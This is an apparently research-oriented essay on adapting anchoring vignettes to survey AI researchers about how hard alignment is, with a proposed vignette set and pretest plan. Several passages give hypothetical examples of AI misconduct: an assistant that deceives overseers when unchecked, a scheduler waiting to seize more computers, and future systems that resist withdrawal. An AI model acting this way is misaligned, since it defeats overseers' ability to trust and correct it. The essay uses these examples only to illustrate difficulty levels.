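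Pemstein and colleagues also found that many historians who rated the 19th century for V-Dem gave higher scores than other experts did to the same countries in the same years. The historians continued their ratings to 1920, so they overlapped for two decades with experts who rated every year from 1900 to the present. Pemstein and colleagues think the historians had lower standards because most countries had been less democratic in the period they knew best. AI researchers who remember when systems could barely hold a conversation may likewise have a different standard for "hard" from those who entered the field recently.

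### What carries over to alignment researchers

V-Dem can work with about five experts, and Bakker and colleagues with a minimum of eight, because they combine the experts' answers into one value for each country or party. An alignment survey has to estimate each respondent's beliefs, possibly from only four ratings, so the small panels in these surveys are not evidence that a small panel of alignment researchers would be enough.

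An analyst could still borrow information between experts, as V-Dem does, by assuming that researchers in the same subfield have similar cut-points. This would make the estimates more stable for people who rated few vignettes. But optimists and pessimists would need separate average cut-points. With a shared average, the model would pull their cut-points together and understate any difference in how the two groups use the scale.

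Weighting experts by reliability would be riskier. V-Dem's model assumes that experts are right on average once it has adjusted for their cut-points, so it gives less weight to an expert who often differs from the others in ways that cut-points don't explain. Suppose 80 optimists and 20 pessimists rated several alignment problems, and the pessimists ranked the problems differently for theoretical reasons. The model would tend to give the pessimists less weight, as if they were careless, and move the estimates towards the majority.

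Experts with strong commitments are harder to avoid in alignment research than in V-Dem's surveys. Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem disqualifies experts with close links to political parties, senior officials or politically affiliated think-tanks. Where impartial experts are scarce, it looks for a group with varied views. An alignment survey could also recruit people with varied views, but it could hardly disqualify people for comparable links, since many of those who know the subject best work for AI companies or for organisations that exist because their founders worried about AI.

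Such commitments could also affect how respondents see the vignettes. The Chapel Hill vignettes failed in Greece even though a party that wants low taxes and privatisation is right-wing almost by definition. Social and cultural questions are more complicated, according to *Analyzing the cross-national comparability of party positions* (2020), because different issues are central in different countries. Alignment difficulty is probably more like these questions than like economic policy. If so, excluding everyone who put the vignettes in an unexpected order could remove many respondents with a particular theory of alignment, although it removed only 8 of 735 when De la Cerda and colleagues did it.

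V-Dem also links countries through experts who rate more than one. "Bridge" experts rate a second country over a long period, and "lateral" experts rate several others for a single year. Some lateral experts rated a country quite differently from its specialists, which initially made the country's score jump in that year. V-Dem now uses lateral ratings to compare how experts use the scale, but leaves them out when it estimates the rated country's score.

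An alignment survey would not need bridge experts for its main question, since everyone rates the same problem. Bridge experts would be useful if the survey divided alignment into specialised problems and asked researchers to rate only those they knew well. Someone who worked on both interpretability and the supervision of very capable systems could then link the ratings of the two groups of specialists. V-Dem's experience suggests checking whether bridge experts see each problem as its specialists do.

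The same idea could link surveys from different years. If AI Impacts had included the same vignettes in 2016 and 2023, it could have checked whether researchers' standards for "harder" had changed. The check would work only if researchers in 2023 still saw the same difficulty in the vignettes, which is doubtful for any problem on which AI systems had made rapid progress.

V-Dem uses a simpler method for newly recruited experts, who mainly rate recent years. It asks them to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well, so that they have the country's whole history in mind. Since V-Dem began doing this, their scores for recent years have been closer to those of experts who rated the full period. A survey team could similarly ask newer AI researchers to rate a few older problems before they rate alignment. The aim would be to give respondents a common standard in advance, whereas anchoring vignettes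 measure the standards they already have.

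## Writing vignettes about alignment difficulty

The Chapel Hill team could describe a party that wants low taxes and privatisation and expect most experts to place it on the right. A team surveying AI researchers has no equally uncontroversial example of a moderately hard alignment problem, because researchers disagree about how hard most of these problems are.

### What a usable vignette needs

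Optimists and pessimists have to take the same facts from a vignette. If the text leaves something out, respondents will fill the gap with their own views about AI, which differ between the two groups. According to *Anchoring Vignettes*, the method clearly fails in educational testing, because people's answers to a shared test question depend on what they know as well as on how they use a scale. The method would fail for the same reason if rating a vignette required researchers to judge an unsolved technical problem.

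Concrete details can divide respondents, although the usual advice is to make vignettes concrete. Grol-Prokopczyk tested three series of health vignettes on 2,550 people in *In pursuit of anchoring vignettes that work* (2017). One series named no condition or medical procedure, while another mentioned heart disease. Groups of respondents perceived the vignettes differently in every series, but the differences were larger, especially by sex and education, when the text was about a particular disease. Naming a training technique in an alignment vignette could have a similar effect, since optimists and pessimists associate different things with it. A vignette can still be exact about quantities, such as how many attempts a team gets.

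The difficulty a vignette describes also has to be close enough to the target ratings that some fall above it and some below. *Anchoring Vignettes* gives the example of a person who can run 500 miles in a day. This vignette would be useless in a mobility survey because everyone is less mobile than that.

The vignettes in a set should also vary along only one dimension. This is awkward for difficulty, because a problem can be hard in several ways. It may take a lot of work, nobody may know where to start, mistakes may stay hidden, or a failure may be impossible to undo. King advises narrowing the concept when it turns out to have more than one dimension, and writing a separate question for any dimension left out.

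Finally, the question after each vignette should match the target question word for word where possible. The 2012 round of PISA, an international survey of school students, is a good model. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* reproduces three of its vignettes about mathematics teachers, which show three levels of concern for students' learning by changing only two facts. One teacher sets homework every other day and always returns the answers before examinations. Another sets it once a week and always returns the answers in time, and the last sets it once a week and never returns the answers in time. Students said how far they agreed with the same statement about each teacher, that the teacher is concerned about students' learning.

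### Known problems, from the steam engine to P versus NP

In 2023 Chris Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, published a diagram of how hard alignment might be. Its five labels are "trivial", "steam engine", "Apollo", "P vs. NP" and "impossible". Apollo is the programme that landed people on the Moon. P versus NP is the unsolved question in computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

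Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the diagram again in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He argues that alignment is at the trivial or steam-engine level if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. But he thinks the Apollo level is still very possible, and he is only somewhat sceptical of the P versus NP level. One of his reasons is that people can still check the work of current models by reading it, but will be unable to when systems do things too complex for people to understand.

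Olah and Hubinger use the labels as possible answers to the question of how hard alignment is. A survey team could instead use them as vignettes, by asking respondents how hard it was to build the steam engine or to reach the Moon. These problems vary widely in difficulty, and respondents don't need a theory of AI to rate them.

The main trouble is hindsight. Respondents know that Apollo succeeded, but *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) suggests that in 1954 most informed observers would have expected a crewed Moon landing to be decades or generations away. A respondent who rates the problem as it looked in 1954 may call it "much harder" than one who rates it as it looks now. Respondents also know different amounts of history. The essay's author tried to estimate how much work each problem took, with these results:

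| Problem | Estimated work, in person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, from about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | about 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, including work still to be done | 6,000–60,000 |

These figures are very rough, since they rely on research by an AI model and the author calls the estimate for P versus NP arbitrary. But if they are even approximately right, the labels are not in order of effort. The author concludes that beyond Apollo the spectrum measures how much a problem needs new ideas that more money and people can't easily produce. Respondents could therefore put P versus NP below Apollo if they think of difficulty as labour, or above it if they think of difficulty as a need for insight.

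People already read the steam-engine label in different ways. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, argues that humanity would probably still die in that case. Its author asks readers to imagine designing a steam-powered vehicle in 1765, without ever having heard of brakes, when a single mistake would kill them. One commenter understood the label to mean the total effort required, however people spend it. Another thought it referred to worlds in which developers do not have to succeed on the first attempt.

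One essay and a few comments cannot show how common each reading is, but they suggest that vignette equivalence could easily fail for known problems, and that the failure might be related to pessimism. A team could reduce the ambiguity by stating the amount of work, the number of failures and the date from which to judge the problem. The words "steam engine" would then add little except associations the team cannot control.

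### Worlds defined by the technique that suffices

A vignette can also describe a level of difficulty by stating what success would require. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) expands Olah's spectrum into ten possible worlds, each defined by the technique that would be sufficient to align AI systems powerful enough to transform society.

| Level | What is enough to align such systems |
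|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, because systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, which adds feedback from AI systems |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise work they could not check unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight improved by AI systems' own research |
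| 6 | Oversight that also inspects a system's internal processes, using interpretability tools |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because experiments are unsafe or come too late |
| 9 | A new approach to AI that replaces deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

A vignette based on level 2 might read: "Suppose human feedback is enough to align even very powerful AI systems. How hard is alignment?" Such vignettes have the same subject and stakes as the target, so respondents are more likely to use the same cut-points for both.

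However, respondents would need a theory of AI to rate these vignettes. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* orders the techniques so that each solves all the problems that earlier ones solve, and more. Martin says he doesn't know how hard each technique will be to develop, and that interpretability could turn out to be much easier than scalable oversight. A respondent who expected this might reasonably rate level 6 as less difficult than level 4.

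Martin also says that the scale is ordinal and that he roughly perceives a big jump between levels 5 and 6 and another between 7 and 8. The vignettes would be less useful if many respondents' beliefs fell within a jump, because no vignette would separate those respondents. Unequal steps would not invalidate the recode or the statistical model.

In a comment on the post, John Wentworth disputed the order of the levels. He reversed the three easiest, taking the first to mean prompting a model without further training. He argued that human feedback rewards systems for deceiving people, and that constitutional AI probably pushes them even harder toward deception. So he expects constitutional AI to work only in the very easiest worlds, and prompting to work in some worlds where the other two fail. Martin replied that human feedback does better than prompting if alignment is easy. Martin and another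 commenter also placed one scenario six levels apart. These are well-considered theoretical positions, so more careful reading would not remove the disagreement.

Joseph Bloom's more basic objection was that the scale describes the world by which solutions would work in it, even though many ideas about those solutions are conjectures about systems nobody has observed. Martin agreed that the scale was more useful for orienting people in governance and strategy than for dividing up reality accurately.

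Difficulty also depends on how capable the AI system is. For Martin, aligning AI "well enough" could mean that a technique keeps working however intelligent systems become, or only that it works on a system that could reduce the overall risk from AI. When Stephen McAleese proposed a second axis for capability, Martin thought it would make the scale correspond better to real things. But *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), the follow-up to Martin's post, rejects the extra axis because beliefs about difficulty and about the capability needed tend to go together. On this account, people who think alignment requires very complex feedback also think that AI would have to do something very difficult to make the world safe, such as building self-replicating nanotechnology. People who expect simpler feedback to suffice tend to think that easier tasks, such as automating cybersecurity, would be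 enough.

This may justify keeping a diagram simple, but in a survey it is a reason to separate the two. If optimists and pessimists imagine systems with different capabilities when they read about level 5, they are rating different cases.

The follow-up also contains stories about individual AI systems, which look more like vignettes. An assistant called Helper gives accurate answers when people could soon catch a lie, but tells its overseers what they want to hear when nobody can check. Planner, at level 6, produces excellent factory schedules while waiting for a safe chance to take over more computers. Everyone can understand what Planner does, but to rate how hard it would be to align, respondents have to predict whether interpretability tools would expose its plan. Optimists and pessimists may well disagree about that.

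### Invented technical problems

A team can avoid disputes about history and AI by inventing a problem and stating the facts that make it hard. These could include how much work it requires, how many approaches fail, whether tests reveal errors, and how often the engineers can try again. Respondents would not have to know or predict anything, because the text would give everyone the same information. This avoids the problem that makes anchoring vignettes unsuitable for educational tests.

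Such facts also correspond to reasons people give for thinking alignment is hard. Hubinger worries about errors that people cannot see. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes levels 8 to 10 as worlds with only one chance to get alignment right, and argues that the resources needed to check whether a technique has worked rise steeply as the level increases.

The vignette's weakness is that its problem is unlike alignment, which makes response consistency less likely. Respondents learn from the vignette that its problem has a solution, but nobody knows whether alignment has one. Someone who uses "extremely hard" only for problems that may have no solution would never choose that rating for the vignette. Respondents may also apply a stricter standard to a technology they think could kill everyone than to an industrial machine.

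Evidence from health surveys suggests that unfamiliar cases can cause this kind of problem. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) wrote vignettes about quality of life for people with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis. In pretests, most participants could identify with the people described, but those who had never experienced an impairment were less likely to empathise with them or to use the answer categories in the same way.

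Invented problems still seem the best starting point. A team can define success the same way in the vignettes and the target, which should bring respondents' cut-points closer together, but better wording cannot settle a disagreement about interpretability.

### An illustrative set of five

The wording below is an illustration that nobody has tested. The target question is:

> AI developers want to build a system that can do any AI research task as well as the best human researchers. It will have open access to the internet, and no person will check each step of its work. The problem is to make the system pursue what its developers intend. They have solved the problem if there is less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system, acting against their intentions, causes a disaster that kills at least 100 people in its first year of use. They start from today's methods, and nobody deliberately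 misuses the system. How hard is this problem?

The answers are "not at all hard", "slightly hard", "moderately hard", "hard", "very hard" and "extremely hard".

Respondents then read five vignettes in random order. All of them use this text, with the gaps filled from the table:

> Engineers want to build a new kind of industrial machine. It cannot learn or make plans. The problem is to make the machine do what its operators intend. The engineers have solved the problem if there is less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the machine, acting against the operators' intentions, causes a disaster that kills at least 100 people in its first year of use. Solving the problem will take ___ person-years of skilled work. In small trials, ___ methods will fail before one succeeds. Tests will reveal ___ of dangerous faults before the full machine goes into use. If a machine fails in use, the engineers can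 replace it and try again ___. How hard is this problem?

| Vignette | Person-years | Methods that fail | Faults that tests reveal | Further attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 100 | 2 | 99% | as often as they like |
| Alder | 1,000 | 5 | 90% | up to 30 times |
| Rowan | 10,000 | 10 | 70% | up to 10 times |
| Birch | 100,000 | 30 | 40% | up to 3 times |
| Cedar | 1 million | 100 | 10% | never |

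The target question specifies the AI system's level of capability so that respondents don't choose their own. It asks about a system that matches the best AI researchers because such a system is relevant to many optimists' plans. Martin cites the view of Jan Leike and colleagues that developers only need to align a system that can automate alignment research, not arbitrarily powerful ones. However, some pessimists may think this system is manageable and be pessimistic only about much more intelligent ones. A second target question could ask about those, with the same answer options and vignettes.

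*The standard of success.* The question sets a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 so that respondents who tolerate different failure rates still rate the same problem. The limit is arbitrary, and published definitions of alignment difficulty differ on the rate. *Understanding how hard alignment is*, for example, measures difficulty by comparing how long it would take to build human-level AI now with how long it would take if people waited until they were more than 95% confident that it was safe. That allows almost 5% doubt, about 50 times the limit used here. The question counts only disasters, which leaves out everyday unreliability, and it gives the system internet access so that respondents don't assume developers could simply lock it away.

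The new question leaves out AI Impacts' phrase "compared to other problems in AI", so that respondents don't choose their own comparison. Its answers would therefore not be comparable with the 2023 ratings. A team that wanted to continue the older series could ask a random half of its sample the original question.

Most of the answer categories are at the hard end because few of AI Impacts' respondents rated alignment easier than other problems. "Extremely hard" gives strong pessimists an answer above "very hard". "Impossible" is left out because every vignette describes a solvable problem, so none could show where a respondent draws the line between "extremely hard" and "impossible". A separate yes-or-no question could identify people who think alignment has no solution.

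A scale with six answers has five cut-points, so five vignettes could provide one near each. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* describes a similar design, with four vignettes for a five-point scale. *Anchoring Vignettes* says that the number of vignettes need not match the number of cut-points. A pilot would have to show where the cut-points are.

The amounts of work are guesses based on *How hard a problem is alignment?*, which puts the work done on AI safety so far at roughly 10,000 person-years and suggests the field may be 10–20% of the way to a solution. That would leave about 40,000 to 90,000 person-years, which is between Rowan and Birch. Someone who expected alignment to take as much work as rocketry did up to Apollo would rate it above Cedar.

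All four facts get worse as the vignettes get harder, so respondents should agree on the order whichever fact matters most to them. They may still disagree about the distances between vignettes. Suppose pessimists care mainly about further attempts and optimists mainly about the amount of work. Pessimists may see a huge step from Birch to Cedar, where further attempts become impossible, while optimists see another tenfold increase in work like the ones before it. Vignette equivalence would then fail even though everyone put the vignettes in the same order.

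A team could avoid this by varying only the amount of work, but a researcher who thinks alignment is hard because errors will stay hidden would then be comparing alignment with problems that are hard for another reason. The four facts are a compromise, and the interviews should show whether it is acceptable.

The machine cannot learn or make plans, which should discourage respondents from imagining that it deceives its operators. The names are neutral, and their alphabetical order does not match the order of difficulty. Topp and colleagues asked patients to apply the same standards to the vignettes as to themselves. The survey should likewise ask respondents to use words such as "hard" the same way when rating the vignettes as they did when rating the AI system.

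### A pretest plan

The pretest begins with think-aloud interviews, like those AI Impacts held with its test respondents. These interviews have no agreed standard. *Thinking-aloud methodology applied to health questionnaire development and validation* (Tasson, Bonato and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 84 studies that described their methods fully. The median study had 21 participants, and the median session lasted 48 minutes. Nearly two-thirds of the studies held only one round of interviews, so they could not test revised questions on new participants.

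For the alignment vignettes, it would be reasonable to interview 12 optimists and 12 pessimists. The team could interview half of them, revise the wording and then interview the other half. If a quarter of pessimists misread a vignette, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 12 interviewed would misread it. If a tenth misread it, the chance is 72%. Interviews can therefore find common misunderstandings but will miss some rarer ones.

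Interviewers should save their own questions until the participant has rated everything, because questions during the task may change how people think. They could then ask:

- What did you imagine the machine to be, and did you think of an AI system?
- Which of the four facts affected your ratings most?
- Did you find any of the numbers hard to believe?
- Would you call the AI problem "hard" for the same reasons as these problems?

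Some participants might doubt that anyone could know Cedar was safe when tests reveal only 10% of its faults. If mostly pessimists said this, the vignette would measure their views about safety rather than how they use the scale. If the groups cared about different facts, the team could keep the share of faults that tests reveal and the number of attempts the same in every vignette, and vary only the work and the failed methods.

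The team then runs a pilot survey, with perhaps 100 optimists and 100 pessimists, to check the ordering. For each pair of neighbouring vignettes, the team counts how many people in each group give the intended order, a tie or the reverse. A pilot of this size would probably detect a difference if 5% of optimists and 20% of pessimists reversed a pair, but not if the figures were 5% and 10%.

The same people should rate the vignettes again about a month later, because a successful pretest does not show that ratings will be stable. In Topp and colleagues' study, 17 pretest participants found the final vignettes clear, but 93 patients who rated them twice, three to six months apart, often changed their answers. The intraclass correlation between the two ratings, which is 1 when they agree perfectly, was no higher than 0.55 for any of the 16 vignettes and was below 0.40 for nine of them. Thinking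 aloud did not reveal whether patients had changed how they judged the vignettes.

The patients' average ratings changed significantly for only three of the 16 vignettes, so most of the individual changes cancelled out. If researchers' ratings changed in the same way, the vignettes might still be usable for comparing optimists and pessimists as groups, but not for correcting one person's answer.

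*Anchoring Vignettes* recommends removing vignettes that are too variable, in the wrong order or uninformative. The team could apply that advice by dropping or rewriting a vignette in any of these cases:

- More than 10% of either group reverses its order with the same neighbour.
- More than half of either group gives it the lowest or the highest answer. *Correcting bias in self-rated quality of life* reports a survey that left out a vignette for a similar reason, because an earlier study's healthy respondents had nearly all rated the same severe case at the bottom of the scale.
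- More than half of all respondents give it the same answer as its neighbour. The team would keep whichever of the two leaves the set with the higher minimum entropy.
- At least three of the 12 interviewees in either group rely on something the text doesn't say, such as the machine hiding its faults.

These thresholds are matters of judgement. If fewer than three vignettes survived, the team should write new ones and repeat the interviews. It should also set the rules before comparing optimists' and pessimists' target ratings. The size of the correction can depend heavily on the vignettes, as it did in the study of work disability. A team that chose them after seeing the results could therefore make the correction look large or small.

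## Testing the two assumptions and what happens when they fail

Vignettes that pass a pretest can still violate one of the method's two assumptions. Pessimists might put the five machines in the intended order but see each of them as harder than optimists do, which would violate vignette equivalence. They might also be quicker to call a problem "very hard" when it concerns AI rather than an industrial machine, which would violate response consistency. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mainly in health surveys, with mixed results.

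### Comparing corrected ratings with an independent measure

The most convincing test compares corrected ratings with a measure that doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale, as King and colleagues did with an eye chart. Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues (2007) tried this with alcohol in *Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales*. About 3,500 students at University College Dublin completed their online survey in spring 2006. Those who drank reported how many drinks they had on a typical drinking day, and rated their drinking over the past year from "mild" to "extreme". They then rated the drinking of a fictional John or Mary, who had a randomly chosen number of drinks on a night out.

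Of the students who typically had seven to nine drinks, 19.6% called their own drinking excessive or extreme, and 19.2% said the same about a character who had seven to ten, compared with 38.7% of all students. Heavy drinkers therefore seem to have applied the same lenient standard to themselves and to the character, as response consistency requires. The match was less close for students who had five or six drinks. *Validating the use of anchoring vignettes for the correction of response scale* (Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues, 2011), the published version of the study, compared several statistical models. The comparison favoured a model that assumed response consistency and used the vignettes to correct the thresholds.

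Drinking is an easy case for the method. Everyone understands "seven drinks" the same way, so vignette equivalence is hardly in doubt, and the vignettes used the same unit as the independent measure. That measure was also a self-report, and heavy drinkers may have understated how much they drank.

Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, obtained worse results with broader concepts. They used a survey of older people in England, in which 1,782 respondents rated their difficulty concentrating or remembering things and 1,280 rated their difficulty moving around. Each respondent also rated three vignettes on the same subject. The independent measures of cognition were nine tests, such as recalling a list of words. For mobility, they were a timed walk and reports of trouble with specific tasks, such as climbing stairs.

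If the correction worked, it should have brought the ratings closer to these measures. Bago d'Uva and colleagues predicted each person's health from characteristics such as age and wealth, with and without the correction, and compared both sets of predictions with those from the independent measures. The correction lowered the correlation from 0.508 to 0.459 for cognition and from 0.421 to 0.401 for mobility. It also moved some differences between groups in the opposite direction to the independent measures. The clearest example was the difference between white and ethnic minority respondents, but this result is tentative because only about 20 people in the cognition sample and 15 in the mobility sample belonged to ethnic minorities.

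Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015) found similarly discouraging results in a comparison of six countries, reported in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*. The correction didn't change how the countries ranked on eyesight or mobility. Ghana had the best eyesight on a vision chart among people aged 50 and over, but it ranked fifth of six on the ratings both before and after correction.

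In education, researchers have checked whether corrected ratings relate to other variables as theory predicts. *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017) reports one such check from the field trial for the 2012 round of PISA. Students who reported more motivation in mathematics tended to do slightly better at it, but places with higher average reported motivation did worse. After the vignette correction, both relationships were positive.

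He and colleagues then analysed the main survey, with 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions. Corrected ratings of teachers' support and classroom management tended to be more comparable between places and slightly more strongly related to mathematics achievement. The correction changed the rankings more, moving Asian education systems to the top for teachers' support.

Corrected ratings may also be more strongly related to achievement because they partly measure careful reading, which helps in a mathematics test. A student's corrected rating depends on how the student rated the vignettes, and He and colleagues found that students who put the vignettes in the wrong order tended to have lower achievement and come from poorer backgrounds.

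An alignment survey has no objective test of what a researcher believes, comparable to an eye chart for vision. The analyst could also ask respondents for a number, such as the chance that developers will miss the 1-in-1,000 failure limit, and use it to check the corrected ratings, as Van Soest and colleagues used the number of drinks. But people's numerical estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how the question is asked, so if the number and the corrected rating disagreed, the analyst would not know which to trust.

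### Testing response consistency

Researchers can also use independent measures to test response consistency, the assumption that people judge themselves and the vignettes by the same standard. Suppose two groups do equally well on the cognitive tests, but one reports more difficulty with memory. If the tests capture everything relevant, the groups must use different cut-points when they rate themselves. Bago d'Uva and colleagues compared these cut-points with those estimated from the vignettes, and rejected response consistency for both cognition and mobility.

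Bago d'Uva and colleagues found that people under 65 who were not working reported more trouble with memory and concentration than working people with the same test scores, but did not judge the vignettes more strictly. They had expected this, because poor health can justify not having a job, though they found no such pattern for mobility. Someone who works on alignment may have a similar reason to call it hard, and someone who sells AI systems may have a reason to call it easy, but neither has a reason to adjust their rating of an industrial machine.

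This test could fail even if response consistency holds, because the cognitive tests may miss real differences in health or respondents may perceive the vignettes differently. Bago d'Uva and colleagues therefore also ran a weaker test that compared only the distances between cut-points, which should not change if these problems move every cut-point by the same amount. The weaker test rejected response consistency for mobility but not for cognition.

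Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues found better results when they plotted both kinds of cut-point for eyesight and mobility. With six countries pooled, the spacing between cut-points was very similar, although it clearly differed for eyesight in Russia. But they could compare only the spacing, and someone who is uniformly stricter about themselves than about other people has the same spacing in both sets of ratings. An alignment survey would be vulnerable to this kind of difference in strictness.

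Another test requires no independent measure. *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* reports a study in which Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues asked members of an internet panel to describe and rate their own health. In a later interview, they showed each respondent vignettes that actually described that respondent's own health. Someone who applies the same standard to themselves and to vignettes should give the description the same rating they gave themselves, provided the description is complete and their health and standards haven't changed.

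Kapteyn and colleagues published the results for sleep, mobility, concentration, breathing and mood in 2011. They found support for response consistency only for sleep. For the other four, either response consistency or one of the additional assumptions failed, and a further analysis suggested that the additional assumptions might be the main problem.

An alignment survey could adapt this design to the illustrative vignettes. Researchers would estimate how many person-years alignment will take, how many methods will fail, what share of dangerous faults tests will reveal and how many further attempts developers will get. A month later, each researcher would rate a vignette about an industrial machine with the same four figures they gave for alignment. Someone who had called alignment "extremely hard" but called the machine "hard" might be using different standards for the two ratings. They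 might also think alignment is harder for a reason the four figures leave out, such as an AI system hiding its faults. People who think alignment is impossible could not provide the figures.

Interviews can help explain such a result. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues cite interviews by Au and Lorgelly, which suggest that violations of response consistency are common. Some young people had trouble imagining someone their age having difficulty walking, or thought they tolerated minor ailments better than most people. But interviewees may not know exactly where they draw the line between "hard" and "very hard", and a few dozen interviews cannot establish how far the standards of two groups differ on average.

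Asking respondents to be consistent may not be enough. The English survey told respondents to assume that the people in the vignettes shared their age and background, yet response consistency still failed the stricter test. *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) also found that matching the characters to the respondent sometimes did not work.

### Checking the order and the distances

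Analysts can test vignette equivalence with the vignette ratings alone. The simplest check is to compare how often each group reverses the intended order, as in the pretest plan. But groups that agree on the order may still perceive different levels of difficulty in the same vignette.

A stricter test compares the distances between vignettes. Bago d'Uva and colleagues proposed fixing the position of one vignette and estimating how far from it each group places the others. For example, optimists might see Cedar as 2 units harder than Hazel, while pessimists see it as 2.6 units harder. Different cut-points cannot explain this difference if each respondent uses the same cut-points for both vignettes. The analyst fits one model in which the distances are equal for all groups and another in which they can differ, then tests whether the second fits significantly better.

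The results from Bago d'Uva and colleagues and Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues show how much stricter this is than checking the order.

| Survey | Vignettes per subject | Respondents using the intended order | Subjects in which the distance test rejected equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people in England | 3 | 93–95% | 2 of 2 |
| Older people in the US | 3 | 71–91% | 5 of 5 |
| Ten countries | 5 | 44–70% | 8 of 8 |

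The order figures treat ties as correct. The figures for the ten countries look worse partly because five vignettes offer more chances for a mistake than three. In large samples, the distance test can also reject equivalence because of trivial differences, so the size of the differences matters. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues express it in standard deviations of the error in perceiving a vignette. Americans with a graduate degree saw the distance between the mildest and most severe pain vignettes as 1.1 standard deviations larger than Americans with no qualifications did, and women saw it as 0.3 larger than men did. Differences between countries were often 1 standard deviation or more and sometimes reached 3.

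The same study could not reject equivalence between Ghana and South Africa on mobility, or between France and the Netherlands on sleep. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* reports tests in eight African and Asian countries, which found violations between countries but equivalence within most of the African countries and within India. AI researchers have more in common than the populations of ten countries, which is some reason to hope that equivalence holds among them. But education alone produced a large difference within the US, and optimists and pessimists differ in their beliefs about the subject of the survey.

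The distance test cannot show which vignette is faulty. If pessimists place Hazel and Cedar farther apart than optimists do, they may see Hazel as easier than optimists do, or they may see Cedar as harder. Dropping one of the two might leave the faulty vignette in the survey.

Evidence that people use a scale differently should not count as a successful test of either assumption. For instance, *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* uses three nationally representative surveys of Qataris from 2013 to 2015, and attributes differences in how social classes rated the vignettes to differences in how they use the scale. But the same differences could appear if richer Qataris imagined the household in an economic vignette as poorer than other Qataris did.

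### Reading the same facts in different ways

A vignette can fail even when its facts are precise. In one pretest in sub-Saharan Africa, some respondents reportedly took a character's ability to run 20 km as a sign of illness, although the survey team had meant it as a sign of excellent health. The distance was clear, but people had different ideas of why someone would run it. Correcting ratings with this vignette would have treated a difference in what running means as a difference in how people use the word "healthy". The anecdote comes without numbers, so it doesn't show how common such misreadings are.

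Something similar happened in the comments on Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*. A reader described a future in which alignment techniques work well as far as anyone can measure, even for systems far more capable than people. Around 2100, people discover that the systems do not do what they want in situations unlike the tests. By then nobody can withdraw the systems, because they resist or the economy depends on them.

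The reader placed this scenario at level 8 or above, since alignment ultimately fails. Martin replied that it could happen at level 2, because people would have had decades of useful help from AI systems and a chance to notice the problem. At level 8, by contrast, techniques break down quickly and unpredictably once systems are about as capable as humans. The reader gave more weight to the final outcome, while Martin gave more to how late the failure came and how much warning there was.

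The two people rated this scenario six levels apart because they disagreed about what makes a world difficult, and the same disagreement probably affects how they would rate alignment itself. If the scenario were a vignette, an analyst would wrongly attribute the gap to different cut-points. Two people cannot show whether optimists and pessimists generally differ in this way, but the example shows that a long and specific description does not guarantee vignette equivalence.

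### A shift that affects every vignette

The earlier example of optimists and pessimists shows how much such a disagreement could distort the comparison. In that example, the true gap in average belief was 0.5, the cut-points for "hard" were 0.5 for optimists and 1.0 for pessimists, and a vignette with a difficulty of 0.75 let the analyst recover the gap.

Suppose that pessimists perceive every vignette as 0.3 harder. They perceive this vignette's difficulty as 1.05, just above their cut-point, so 52% of them call it "hard". The analyst assumes that its difficulty is 0.75 for everyone and concludes that the pessimists' cut-point is 0.7. Since equal shares of the two groups call alignment "hard", the analyst estimates that their beliefs differ by only 0.2, the difference between the cut-points of 0.7 and 0.5.

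| Extra difficulty pessimists see in the vignettes | Pessimists calling the vignette "hard" | Their estimated cut-point | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 29% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 40% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 52% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The corrected gap is the true gap minus the extra difficulty that pessimists see in the vignettes. If that extra difficulty is 0.5, the two groups rate the vignette identically, and the analyst concludes that they also use the scale identically and hold the same beliefs. If it is 0.7, the correction makes pessimists look more optimistic than the optimists.

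Beliefs about AI could easily cause a shift of this kind, especially if the vignettes are about AI. Someone who thinks alignment is hard because systems will learn to deceive their overseers will see the same danger in a vignette about an AI assistant. In health research, *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* similarly warns that the correction weakens if personality affects how people interpret the health level in a vignette, and that personal experience of an illness could also change the ratings.

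Even vignettes about industrial machines may not be neutral. Some people may be pessimists partly because they believe in general that engineers underestimate risks, or that tests miss more than their designers think. When a vignette describes tests that will reveal 90% of a machine's dangerous faults, they might not believe it, and so see a harder problem than the text describes.

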